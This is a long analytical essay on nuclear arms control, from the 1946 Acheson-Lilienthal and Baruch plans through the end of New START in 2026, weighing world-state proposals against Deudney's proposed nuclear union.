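Countries and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually build power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive from the Authority that made it useless for bombs unless removed. The chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on safe and dangerous activities explains that the consultants decided against a total monopoly because it would have upset so many industrial and economic practices that countries might never have agreed to it. They estimated that the Authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power.

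The Authority's ownership changed what counted as a violation. When only the Authority may mine uranium, anybody else's mine is a violation from the day it opens, whatever the owner intends. Inspectors don't have to show that its output is going into bombs, as they would if governments could mine for peaceful purposes. The consultants called this kind of violation a "red light". A secret programme would need illegal mines, refineries and reactors before it had a single bomb, and other countries might notice any of them. The plan therefore both shortened detection delay and lengthened breakout time. The consultants thought a government that diverted fuel from a licensed power station might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

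Two of the plans' technical assumptions were shaky. Wu (1972) reported in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the American Congress, that denaturing had still not been demonstrated in practice a quarter of a century later. Diluting uranium-235 with the more common uranium-238 does make it unusable in bombs, but no equally good method exists for plutonium. Prospectors also later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946, so the Authority would have had far more ground to watch.

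### Spreading the plants among countries

The Authority would have had no army. Barnard and colleagues accepted that it could not defend a plant against its host country, and they thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They relied instead on distributing facilities among countries. All the important plants were then in the United States, so other countries had only American good intentions to protect them. The Authority's charter would set out a plan to spread mines, reactors, separation plants and stockpiles so that no country had a decisive share. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would have similar ones on theirs and could start making bombs too. The Authority would also keep stockpiles small and denature them where it could.

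Wu quotes one of the group, who imagined during the drafting how a seizure would go. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and take over the factory. Even with good scientists, he needs about a year to produce a bomb. The other members get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, so they go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the factory first.

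Spreading atomic plants among countries would have protected only those that had a plant or an ally with one. A small state next to Ruritania with no reactor would have depended on others to fight for it. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the remedy was for other countries to seize theirs. If the plan broke down, the great powers would begin an arms race from roughly equal positions. That is better than starting from unequal ones, but it is a balance of power and not a binding restraint.

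### What Baruch changed

In March 1946 President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, partly because the Senate trusted him not to give away secrets. Baruch presented it on 14 June, at the first meeting of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He kept the Authority but weakened its control over mines from ownership to a vaguer "dominion". Mining executives had lobbied him, and the mining engineer on his staff had advised that full ownership would be hard to manage.

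Baruch's largest addition to the consultants' plan was punishment for violations. The consultants had left it out because they expected a serious violation to lead to war and thought the machinery for punishment was a matter for politicians. Baruch listed offences, such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant, and wanted the Security Council to punish them without its five permanent members being able to veto the punishment. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the commission. According to Wu, Baruch estimated that the consultants' plan would give three months to a year of warning, and he thought new technology could shorten that. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties as unworkable. Lilienthal conceded that his plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson thought absolute security was unattainable.

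The United States was reversing its position on the veto. When governments negotiated the United Nations Charter, American officials had insisted on a veto because they would not let other countries order American forces into a war. In 1946 they asked the Soviet Union to give up its veto on atomic energy, the field where it was weakest.

The other dispute was over when the United States would give up its bombs. Lilienthal's consultants had not wanted to write about this because they feared a timetable would suggest distrust of other countries. Acheson's committee insisted, so the consultants added a section. The Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, then take over the plants, and deal with explosives only at the end. The United States could keep making bombs in the meantime, and if the plan collapsed halfway, it would still have its plants. Baruch promised that the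 United States would stop production and dispose of its bombs once effective control was in place, but neither he nor his successors said exactly which stage that would be. In July Truman wrote to him that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it.

### The Soviet counterproposal and the end of the talks

On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws. Committees would meanwhile work out how to share scientific knowledge and how to check compliance. The veto would stay. Gromyko later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because the Authority would interfere in the internal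 life of states. Soviet negotiators eventually accepted periodic inspection of declared plants, but they refused resident inspectors and proposed almost nothing to deal with hidden plants.

Under Gromyko's schedule, the United States would have had no bombs after three months and no way to learn whether the Soviet Union was building any. Wu notes that the Soviets themselves recognised that nothing guaranteed a treaty on control would follow the one on disarmament.

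The commission sent its first report, which largely followed the American plan, to the Security Council on 31 December 1946. Ten of the commission's twelve members had approved it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. The Soviet Union voted against the second report in September 1947. By May 1948 the commission had admitted that it had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the reports, and in the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6, with 4 abstentions. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

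### Mutual restraint and a superior in the two plans

The Authority would have stood above the member states, but only in atomic energy. It could have refused licences, sent geologists across borders and reserved research on explosives for itself. A government that opened its own mine would have been disobeying the Authority as well as breaking a promise to the other member states.

Other parts of the plans gave member states some control over the Authority. Barnard and colleagues suggested that the Security Council or another United Nations body oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies, by examining its budget and investigating its conduct. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might first have to persuade the International Court. The commission's second report went further by proposing that a treaty, rather than the Authority, set the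 division of plants and stocks among countries, so that the Authority's staff could never shift the military balance by moving a stockpile. Under the consultants' plan, the Authority would own the plants but the states would keep all the armed force, so production would be hierarchical while enforcement remained close to anarchic.

Baruch's plan also placed enforcement under a higher authority. National governments would have kept their own soldiers, so the plan did not amount to a world state, but a majority of the Security Council could have sent those soldiers against the Soviet Union over its objection. Ten of the commission's twelve members sided with the United States, so Soviet leaders could easily imagine how such a vote would go. They would have had no way to restrain the enforcer. Gromyko's plan had the opposite defect, because nobody could have enforced it.

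Baruch probably gained little by this provision. Countries willing to fight over a stolen reactor could have done so without the Security Council's approval, and the American delegation itself pointed out that the Charter recognises a right of self-defence. A resolution would not have persuaded reluctant countries to fight the Red Army. The veto clause mainly gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to reject the plan. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official whom Wu quotes, thought it let Soviet diplomats oppose the plan "for the wrong reason".

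### Why the plan failed

The veto clause was a mistake, but it did not decide the outcome. Without it, the Soviets would have had one less excuse to reject the Baruch Plan. They would still have objected to international ownership and resident inspectors, which were also part of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. An authority with neither could hardly have found a hidden plant.

The American monopoly did more damage, because it made every timetable unfair to one side. The American schedule required the Soviet Union to admit foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet schedule required the United States to give up its bombs before the surveyors were let in. Even full disarmament would have left the Americans with people who knew how to build a bomb. The monopoly also made delay seem acceptable in Washington. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior scientific advisers,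 estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought twenty years was more likely, which gave officials who believed him little reason to make concessions in 1946.

The two governments also had other reasons to distrust each other. Joseph Stalin's government barred nearly all foreigners, and inspectors travelling freely would have seen how weak the country was after the war. The United States was watching Soviet power spread over eastern Europe. American planners gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept, which is one of Wu's main criticisms. She concludes that both sides would have had to make concessions beyond anything normal in international relations.

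Distrust was probably the main cause of the failure, and the American monopoly made it worse. The talks did not revive when the monopoly ended in 1949, but this is weak evidence because the Cold War was well under way by then. No one proved that every possible design would have failed. The United States could have offered to stop making bombs on the day the first surveyors entered the Soviet Union, but it never did. The offer would have risked little, since the United States could resume production, and it would have revealed whether the Soviets objected to American bombs or to foreign inspectors.

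### The case for a world state

If distrust between independent states had defeated the plan, one possible conclusion was that states had to give up their independence. Deudney writes in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that in the first years after 1945, nearly everyone who thought nuclear weapons required a new world order thought it had to be a world state. They disagreed about how to create one and how much power it needed.

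As Deudney summarises him, James Burnham, an American writer and former Marxist, took the imperial view that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union quickly and then form a world government. A committee at the University of Chicago preferred a world government formed by consent, and in 1948 it published a draft constitution for a liberal and democratic federal world republic. More cautious federalists proposed a world state whose only power would be a monopoly of nuclear weapons, to keep the peace among countries that otherwise governed themselves.

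All of them worried that a world state might become a despotism nobody could escape. They proposed many checks and balances, but Deudney thought none looked strong enough to rely on. A check strong enough to stop a force that can disarm the United States or the Soviet Union may also let a great power defy that force. Even the minimal version has this difficulty, because a body with the only nuclear weapons on Earth could dominate without any other powers.

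Hans Morgenthau, the realist who saw the American founding as an event within one nation, thought a world state was necessary but would not be possible until people felt a loyalty to the world comparable to nationalism. Scheuerman's *The (classical) Realist vision of global reform* shows that E. H. Carr, John Herz, Reinhold Niebuhr and Frederick Schuman, all realists of the same period, also regarded a world state as a desirable long-term goal. They thought it depended on a "supranational society", a dense network of social ties that reformers would have to build along with the common institutions it would support. Scheuerman uses this history to argue against present-day realists who dismiss global reform as utopian.

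The condition is reasonable, but it can become circular, because people who fear attack from one another are slow to form a society. Building the society and the institutions together eases the problem without removing it. A shared society is also not enough to prevent war, since the American states had one in 1861 and still fought each other.

Campbell Craig's *Glimmer of a New Leviathan* (2003) traces how the hydrogen bomb unsettled Morgenthau and Niebuhr, who had both regarded war between great powers as a permanent part of politics. Once such a war could kill most of the people it was meant to protect, their reasoning led them towards a world sovereign, though neither fully embraced the idea. Kenneth Waltz avoided this conclusion by trusting nuclear deterrence to keep the peace. Craig finds that trust hard to justify because deterrence would have to work for ever.

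Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that people and states struggle to have others recognise them as equals, and that increasingly destructive weapons make it more dangerous to refuse that recognition. In his account, this moves the states system from bare coexistence to a society of states, then to collective security and finally to a common authority over force, perhaps within one or two centuries and without anyone having to intend it. Wendt's world state could leave armies in national hands as long as a common body could make binding decisions about their use, so it is closer to what Deudney calls world government than the title suggests. The claim of inevitability is the weak point, because a nuclear war could end the process at any stage and a powerful state may find it easier to suppress demands for recognition than to grant them.

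### Deudney's reply: both routes are blocked

Deudney bases his doubt that a world state will arise on how states formed in the past. The first route was conquest, which requires a great inequality of force. One group became much stronger than its neighbours, the balance of power broke down, and the winner subordinated everyone within reach. For example, a king with the only cannon in a region could batter down his rivals' castles and collect their taxes.

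Nuclear weapons block this route because they make rivals easier to destroy but harder to conquer. A weaker state with a few deliverable bombs can ruin the conqueror's cities, and the conqueror cannot try to disarm it without risking that. Deudney therefore does not expect power on Earth to become unequal enough for conquest again. He calls it paradoxical that the weapons that make anarchy unbearable also obstruct conquest, the traditional way out.

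The other historical route was union against an outside enemy, which was part of Hamilton's case for the American Constitution. A world state would have nobody outside it to unite against, though Deudney allows that human colonies in space could become a threat to Earth. Dangers such as climate change threaten everyone, but they come mostly from the unintended effects of what everyone does, so people can't ally against those responsible as they would against an invader.

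Burnham's proposal is the hardest case for the first half of this argument, because in 1946 only the United States had the bomb. Even then, it lacked the means to conquer the world. It had only a handful of bombs, and by the middle of the year its army was down to about 1.4 million soldiers, after nearly seven million had gone home. It might have burned several Soviet cities, but it could not have occupied and governed the largest country in the world, let alone the rest. The distinction between destroying and conquering therefore held even before the Soviet Union had a bomb. It would be weaker if some later technology let one state disable the weapons of all the others.

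The second half is more open to dispute. Wendt replies that a community can define itself against its own past rather than a foreigner, and West Germans did something similar after 1945. Deudney's two routes also leave out a third, in which states agree to merge because they fear one another. A nuclear war might frighten them into it. Deudney once expected the use of nuclear weapons to bring about a great reform of world order, but he now thinks it might as easily start another round of arming and further use.

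The agreement to merge remains logically possible despite Deudney's argument about routes. But he can argue that governments willing to accept that much restraint would not need to create a sovereign. They could deepen arms control step by step until no one, including any common body, had nuclear weapons ready to use.

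## American–Soviet arms control and its decline

Between 1972 and 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union (Russia after 1991) limited parts of their nuclear forces by treaty. No other rivals able to destroy each other have tried mutual restraint on this scale, and the deeper arms control that Deudney prefers to a world state would build on it. Each government checked that the other kept its promises, and the treaties created no authority above them like the one in the 1946 plans.

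The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the US government. The Soviet stockpile passed 40,000 in the mid-1980s, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the United States had about 3,700 usable warheads in January 2026 and Russia about 4,400. Including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, the totals were 5,042 and 5,420.

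The treaties explain only part of this reduction. As Deudney points out, they mainly limited the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads, not the warheads themselves. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel public promises, without a treaty or inspections.

### Deterrence and the incentive to strike first

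Nuclear deterrence depends on the weapons that would survive an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. A thousand missiles in silos that an enemy could destroy in a morning may deter less than a few submarines that nobody can find. When both sides have a second-strike capability, neither gains by firing first and both can wait safely. Waiting becomes dangerous if either side doubts that its weapons would survive, and Hobbes's argument for striking first then applies again.

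Missiles that carry several warheads that can be aimed at different targets make it more dangerous to wait before launching. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 silos and has nothing left. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and still have 80. Kristensen and Korda note that such weapons may push leaders to launch early in a crisis, and that Russia and the United States have long cited this danger as a reason to keep missiles on high alert. They estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert.

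Arms control in this tradition therefore concerns the kinds of weapons each side has as well as their number. An agreement that leaves both sides with many warheads can still make war less likely if it removes the advantage of striking first.

### A treaty against defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 deliberately kept both countries vulnerable by limiting missile defenses. If a surprise attack destroyed 900 of a country's 1,000 warheads, the country could fire only the remaining 100 in reply. A rival with 200 interceptors might stop most of them, although the same interceptors would do little against all 1,000. A missile defense is thus most useful to the side that strikes first. The other side will tend to see it as preparation for an attack, whatever its builder intends, and will respond by adding missiles or planning to fire sooner.

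American officials put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, and he rejected it because he thought defensive weapons saved lives. Five years later his government accepted it. The treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two local sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States built one beside missile silos in North Dakota and shut it in 1976.

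The parties also agreed to put new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward, because a large radar deep inland could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking satellites, then admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The United States could tolerate six years of argument because such a radar is enormous, takes years to build and is useless without interceptors, so the detection delay was much shorter than the breakout time.

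The ABM Treaty shows that rivals can deliberately leave each other the means of retaliation, and keep doing so for thirty years. The two sides still competed. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile, and their combined total of long-range warheads more than doubled by the mid-1980s.

### Counting and inspecting

The main limits, and the terms for leaving, were as follows.

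| Treaty | In force | Limit for each side | Means of checking | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 1972–2002 | One site with 100 interceptors (after the 1974 protocol) | Satellites and other national means | Six months |
| INF | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspection on site until 2001, then national means | Six months |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, by the treaty's counting rules | Satellites, data exchanges and inspection on site | Six months |
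| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Three months |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was the simplest to check, because after the deadline for elimination a single forbidden missile was a violation. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. Making sure that neither side built more was harder. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors lived beside the plant for thirteen years and could X-ray what left it. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah.

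Negotiators of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that number. Inspectors had to confirm the type and check that no missile carried more. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so inspectors had to verify that number. An American or Russian team arrived in the other country at little more than a day's notice and then named the base it wanted to inspect. The base commander declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose, keeping the contents covered to hide the design, and the inspectors counted the objects under the covers. The two countries carried out 328 inspections of various kinds under New START before the visits stopped.

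New START deliberately undercounted bomber weapons. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States has 65 nuclear-capable bombers and about 300 weapons at their bases, which the treaty would have counted as at most 65 warheads. Bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack because they take hours to reach their targets and their crews can turn back. The treaty also did not count warheads in storage.

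The inspectors worked for the rival government, and no international agency took part. A joint commission heard complaints but could not rule on them. A party could leave if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it alone judged whether they had.

### How the treaties ended

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He wanted defences against states such as North Korea and did not accuse Russia of a violation. The treaty ended in June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had been signed but had never taken effect. START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

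The United States has built few interceptors since withdrawing from the ABM Treaty. By 2025 it had 44 designed to stop intercontinental missiles, fewer than the treaty allowed at one site. But the competition between missile defences and offensive missiles that the treaty was meant to prevent has resumed. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile, as his answer to the withdrawal. Russia would probably have modernised its forces anyway, though perhaps not with weapons designed so plainly to evade missile defences. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that Russia claimed a Burevestnik flight of more than 14,000 kilometres in 2025, and that Golden Dome, the missile defence President Donald Trump plans, is estimated to cost $1.2 trillion.

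The INF Treaty broke down over an alleged violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials believed the tests had begun several years earlier, and inspections under the treaty had ended long before the accusation. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States could not force Russia to give up the missile, so it withdrew in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested its own ground-launched cruise missile. Both countries have since deployed weapons that the treaty would have banned. The American army sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in 2024. Russia showed its Oreshnik ballistic missile operating in Belarus in December 2025 and has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026 according to SIPRI.

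Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russian participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia's last declaration, of September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons*. Both governments promised to keep to the limits until 2026, but neither could now inspect the other's weapons, and the United States soon stopped sharing most of its data.

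New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides worked out a successor, but Trump turned him down. American officials wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (Kommersant) reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two governments were not talking about arms control.

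### Since New START

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026) promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but sets no limits on weapons. It repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a formula that Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) traces to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A week before the meeting, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a report that the three countries were discussing limits on artificial intelligence in their nuclear arsenals, but the declaration does not mention any.

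The day after the summit, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, the state outlet RT reported (*Рябков*, 2026). The Arms Control Association wants the three countries, with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

China is a serious obstacle to a new treaty. It has long resisted formal talks on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026). Its arsenal is indeed much smaller, at about 620 warheads, but it is growing faster than any other, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. American officials must deter both Russia and China, so they find it harder to accept a treaty that limits the American and Russian arsenals while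 China could catch up.

Kristensen and Korda found that the United States had not moved reserve warheads onto its missiles during 2025, but thought it might once New START lapsed. SIPRI expects both the United States and Russia to deploy more warheads. Outsiders will also find it harder to track these deployments, because official figures on the two forces came from the treaty's declarations.

### Repair, reform or revolution

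Deudney sorts opinion about nuclear weapons into three schools by how much each thinks the weapons require states to change. The repair school thinks better strategy and better forces are enough. Its members see nuclear weapons as one more military invention, which states should deploy, threaten to use and, if necessary, use. They expect further inventions to counter these weapons. They want many weapons and many options for using them, and they distrust most arms control.

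The reform school relies on deterrence and uses diplomacy and arms control to make it safer. Its members worry about accidents, false alarms and crises that unfold too quickly for leaders to think. The ABM Treaty typifies what they have achieved. They leave states in charge of their own weapons, and Deudney describes their aim as moderating anarchy while preserving it.

The revolution school, which includes Deudney and the advocates of a world state, holds that the state system must change because states can no longer protect their people. Deudney complains that many writers use "the nuclear revolution" to mean the adoption of deterrence, which he regards as a moderate reform.

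Deudney judges that repair has influenced governments most, and recent American planning suggests that it still does. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes plans to give the president more options for using small numbers of nuclear weapons in regional wars. The plans may also put less weight on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy or intercept an enemy's long-range weapons before they land. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official responsible for policy, said of China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". This is close to the premise of the ABM Treaty, but the United States has adopted it alone and can drop it without telling anybody.

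### Impossible when necessary?

Colin Gray, a strategist of the repair school, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is "impossible when necessary, and unnecessary when possible". In his view, states can agree on limits only when they trust each other enough not to need them.

The dates give his argument considerable support. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. As hostility returned, the treaties ended. Russia cited the war in Ukraine when it suspended New START, just when inspections would have been most useful.

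But other events count against his argument. In May 1972, President Richard Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow while the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Russian and American officers kept inspecting each other's missile bases for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and both countries met New START's limits on time in 2018. Rivals that need limits can evidently keep them, at least while neither is fighting a war in which it sees the other as a party.

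Gray's claim is also hard to refute, because he can classify any treaty that succeeds as unnecessary. A test would have to measure hostility before the negotiations and independently of their result. The claim is more defensible as a warning that agreements are weakest when relations are worst than as a law.

### Did the bomb keep the peace?

Many deterrence theorists attribute the absence of war between the superpowers to nuclear weapons rather than arms control. Kenneth Waltz thought a modest force able to retaliate was enough to deter an attack. The superpowers went 27 years without fighting each other before the ABM Treaty, and they have not fought since it ended, so the treaties cannot be the main reason for the peace.

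Arms controllers of the reform school accept that deterrence prevents deliberate attack, but they claim that treaties lower the risk of unplanned war by making forces less vulnerable and the states that own them better informed. The absence of war is weak evidence for or against this claim.

Near misses are more informative. Deudney cites later research showing that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came closer to nuclear use than people had thought, and that luck played a large part in the outcome. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Kristensen and Korda report that both sides took care to keep the fighting conventional, which a deterrence theorist can count as a success. But two nuclear powers had still fought, and a peace that depends on careful handling of each crisis is less secure than Waltz supposed.

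Keir Lieber and Daryl Press raise a different objection in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They ask why nuclear-armed states still compete for arms, allies and advantage if their weapons make them safe from attack. According to a review in the magazine *Providence*, they give three reasons. A few bombs do not guarantee retaliation, so states build larger forces. Even a secure force may not stay secure, because rivals keep looking for ways to find and destroy it. And because nobody believes a government would start a nuclear war over a small conventional attack, states also want conventional armies and intermediate nuclear options. Lieber and Press conclude that power politics continues, although they credit nuclear weapons with keeping the peace among great powers.

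Lieber and Press argue mainly against the belief that deterrence calms international politics by itself, a belief Deudney does not share. Much of their evidence supports his view, because a stalemate that states must keep spending to preserve is poor protection. But the evidence also weakens the case for his remedy. If states will always try to escape from mutual vulnerability, they will abandon any treaty that preserves it once the technology looks promising, as the United States did in 2001. Lieber and Press expect little further arms reduction for this reason. Deudney agrees that invention tends to make each agreement obsolete, and wants limits on testing and developing new weapons. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, which suggests that the urge to escape is strong but not irresistible, though for much of that time neither side's engineers could have built a shield that worked.

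### A milder anarchy

Deudney rejects the claim that arms control has failed, arguing that states failed to persist with measures that had appreciably reduced the danger. This is fair for the ABM Treaty, which the United States left without alleging a breach, and largely fair for New START, which both sides observed for years. It is less convincing for the INF Treaty. If Russia was violating that treaty, as the United States alleged and NATO concluded, the treaty had stopped restraining Russia before either side withdrew.

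Where the reply is fair, accepting it also means conceding that the United States and Russia dropped measures that worked, and that nobody could stop them. Russia could not hold the United States to the ABM Treaty, and the United States could not get its inspectors back into Russian bases. The only penalty for leaving an agreement was that the other side was no longer bound either.

The treaties also did not restrict either leader's power to order a launch. On any day between 1972 and 2026, either could have fired thousands of warheads, or hundreds in later years, without violating the limits on how many his country could own. Because both leaders kept that freedom, the two countries remained in anarchy rather than negarchy. The treaties made this anarchy milder while they lasted, with fewer weapons, less fear of a first strike and much better information.

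The exit clauses alone do not settle the matter, because the nuclear union that Deudney proposes would also let members withdraw. What a member can do after leaving, and how soon, matters at least as much. When New START expired, the United States had about 1,930 usable warheads in storage and Russia about 2,600. Some American missiles that carry one warhead can take three. Both countries could exceed the old limits without building anything, so three months' notice would have given the other side little time to do more than load its own stored warheads.

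## Deudney's proposed nuclear union

Under Deudney's proposed nuclear union, neither states nor any world body would have nuclear weapons ready to use. States would keep only the ability to rebuild them, slowly and under one another's observation. The union would be confederal, so its members would remain sovereign, and its common institutions would have almost no armed force of their own. Members could leave, as New START also allowed, but a departing member would have no stored warheads to deploy.

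Deudney calls the wider order "whole Earth security". It would regulate only the most destructive technologies, leave the rest of politics to states, and keep areas outside any state's territory, such as the high seas and orbital space, free of strategic weapons. In *Whole Earth Security*, Deudney (1983) had already argued that the satellites and sensors then making the superpowers' rivalry more dangerous could also support a system of mutual security. In the 2024 chapter, he takes up the realists' comparison of states to billiard balls and says that nuclear weapons have turned the balls into eggs. He wants an arrangement like an egg carton, which would protect states without merging them into a world state.

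### The four sets of measures

The first set concerns fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium needed to make a bomb. Deudney estimates that the world's stock would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium, and its radiation makes it detectable. Members would draw up a complete inventory, stop producing plutonium and enrich less uranium. They would then dismantle all deployed weapons. They could give the remaining material to a global guardian force with a nuclear monopoly, or burn what they can in reactors and bury the rest, but Deudney expects the nuclear states to resist both. He prefers a "recessed" or "virtual" arsenal, in which each member would keep the means of rebuilding its weapons at isolated, heavily fortified sites with air and missile defences. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would monitor one another's.

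Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces this idea to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to spread atomic plants among countries. Jonathan Schell developed it in *The Abolition* (1984) because he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without founding a world government. In his version, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, observes that the idea appeals to the self-help reasoning that realists normally use against disarmament. A government that can rebuild its own weapons does not have to rely on anyone else to answer a violation. In the United States, the Bush and Obama administrations applied a little of this logic when they argued that a factory able to make new warheads would let them keep fewer in reserve, although neither proposed to give up the deployed ones.

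The second set of measures would slow the invention of weapons. Test bans make it hard to develop new weapons, and Deudney would add restraints at earlier stages. States would publish the results of all their weapons tests or, preferably, test only in cooperation with one another. They would also open their laboratories, as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950. Deudney's model is Antarctica, where a treaty combines disarmament with open science and visits at short notice. He admits that opening weapons laboratories would be radical. It would also conflict with one of his reasons for abolition, the danger that terrorists or cults will acquire a bomb. Laboratories would therefore have to admit other members' inspectors, and the inspectors' findings would have to stay unpublished.

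The third set would divide authority over nuclear weapons. An American president can now order their use without anyone's consent. Deudney wants "concurrent authorities", so that more than one actor has to agree. In an interview with Deudney, Luis Cabrera described a version in which a global agency would hold some of the launch codes and release them only if certain criteria were met. Slower weapons make sharing authority practical, because a leader with three months to decide, unlike one with ten minutes, can consult a legislature. Members would also make matching changes to their constitutions, so that each government's own law would bind it.

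The last set is education and ceremony. Schools in every member country would teach what nuclear weapons do, and leaders would swear oaths to the union and meet periodically to renew them. Deudney also suggests that members occasionally explode a bomb together in some remote place, with the responsible leaders sitting at the minimum safe distance, because he worries that people forget weapons they never see. The explosion would fit his rule that states test only together, but it would require someone to build a bomb.

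### Lengthening the fuse: a worked example

"Lengthening the fuse" means increasing the time between a decision to use nuclear weapons and the ability to do it. Suppose that every member of the union needs 90 days to rebuild its first usable weapon. One member starts in secret, and the others find out after 14 days and start at once. The cheater has a bomb on day 90 and the others have theirs on day 104, so the cheater leads by 14 days. In general:

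lead = detection delay + responder's rebuilding time − cheater's rebuilding time

If the rebuilding times are equal, they cancel out and the lead equals the detection delay. The table shows the effect of changing them. All the figures are invented, and the detection delay is 14 days throughout.

| Cheater's rebuilding time | Responder's rebuilding time | Cheater's first bomb | Responder's first bomb | Cheater's lead |
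|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | Day 90 | Day 104 | 14 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | Day 60 | Day 104 | 44 days |
| 90 days | 60 days | Day 90 | Day 74 | None: the responder is 16 days ahead |
| 10 days | 10 days | Day 10 | Day 24 | 14 days |
| 360 days | 360 days | Day 360 | Day 374 | 14 days |
| 324 days | 360 days | Day 324 | Day 374 | 50 days |

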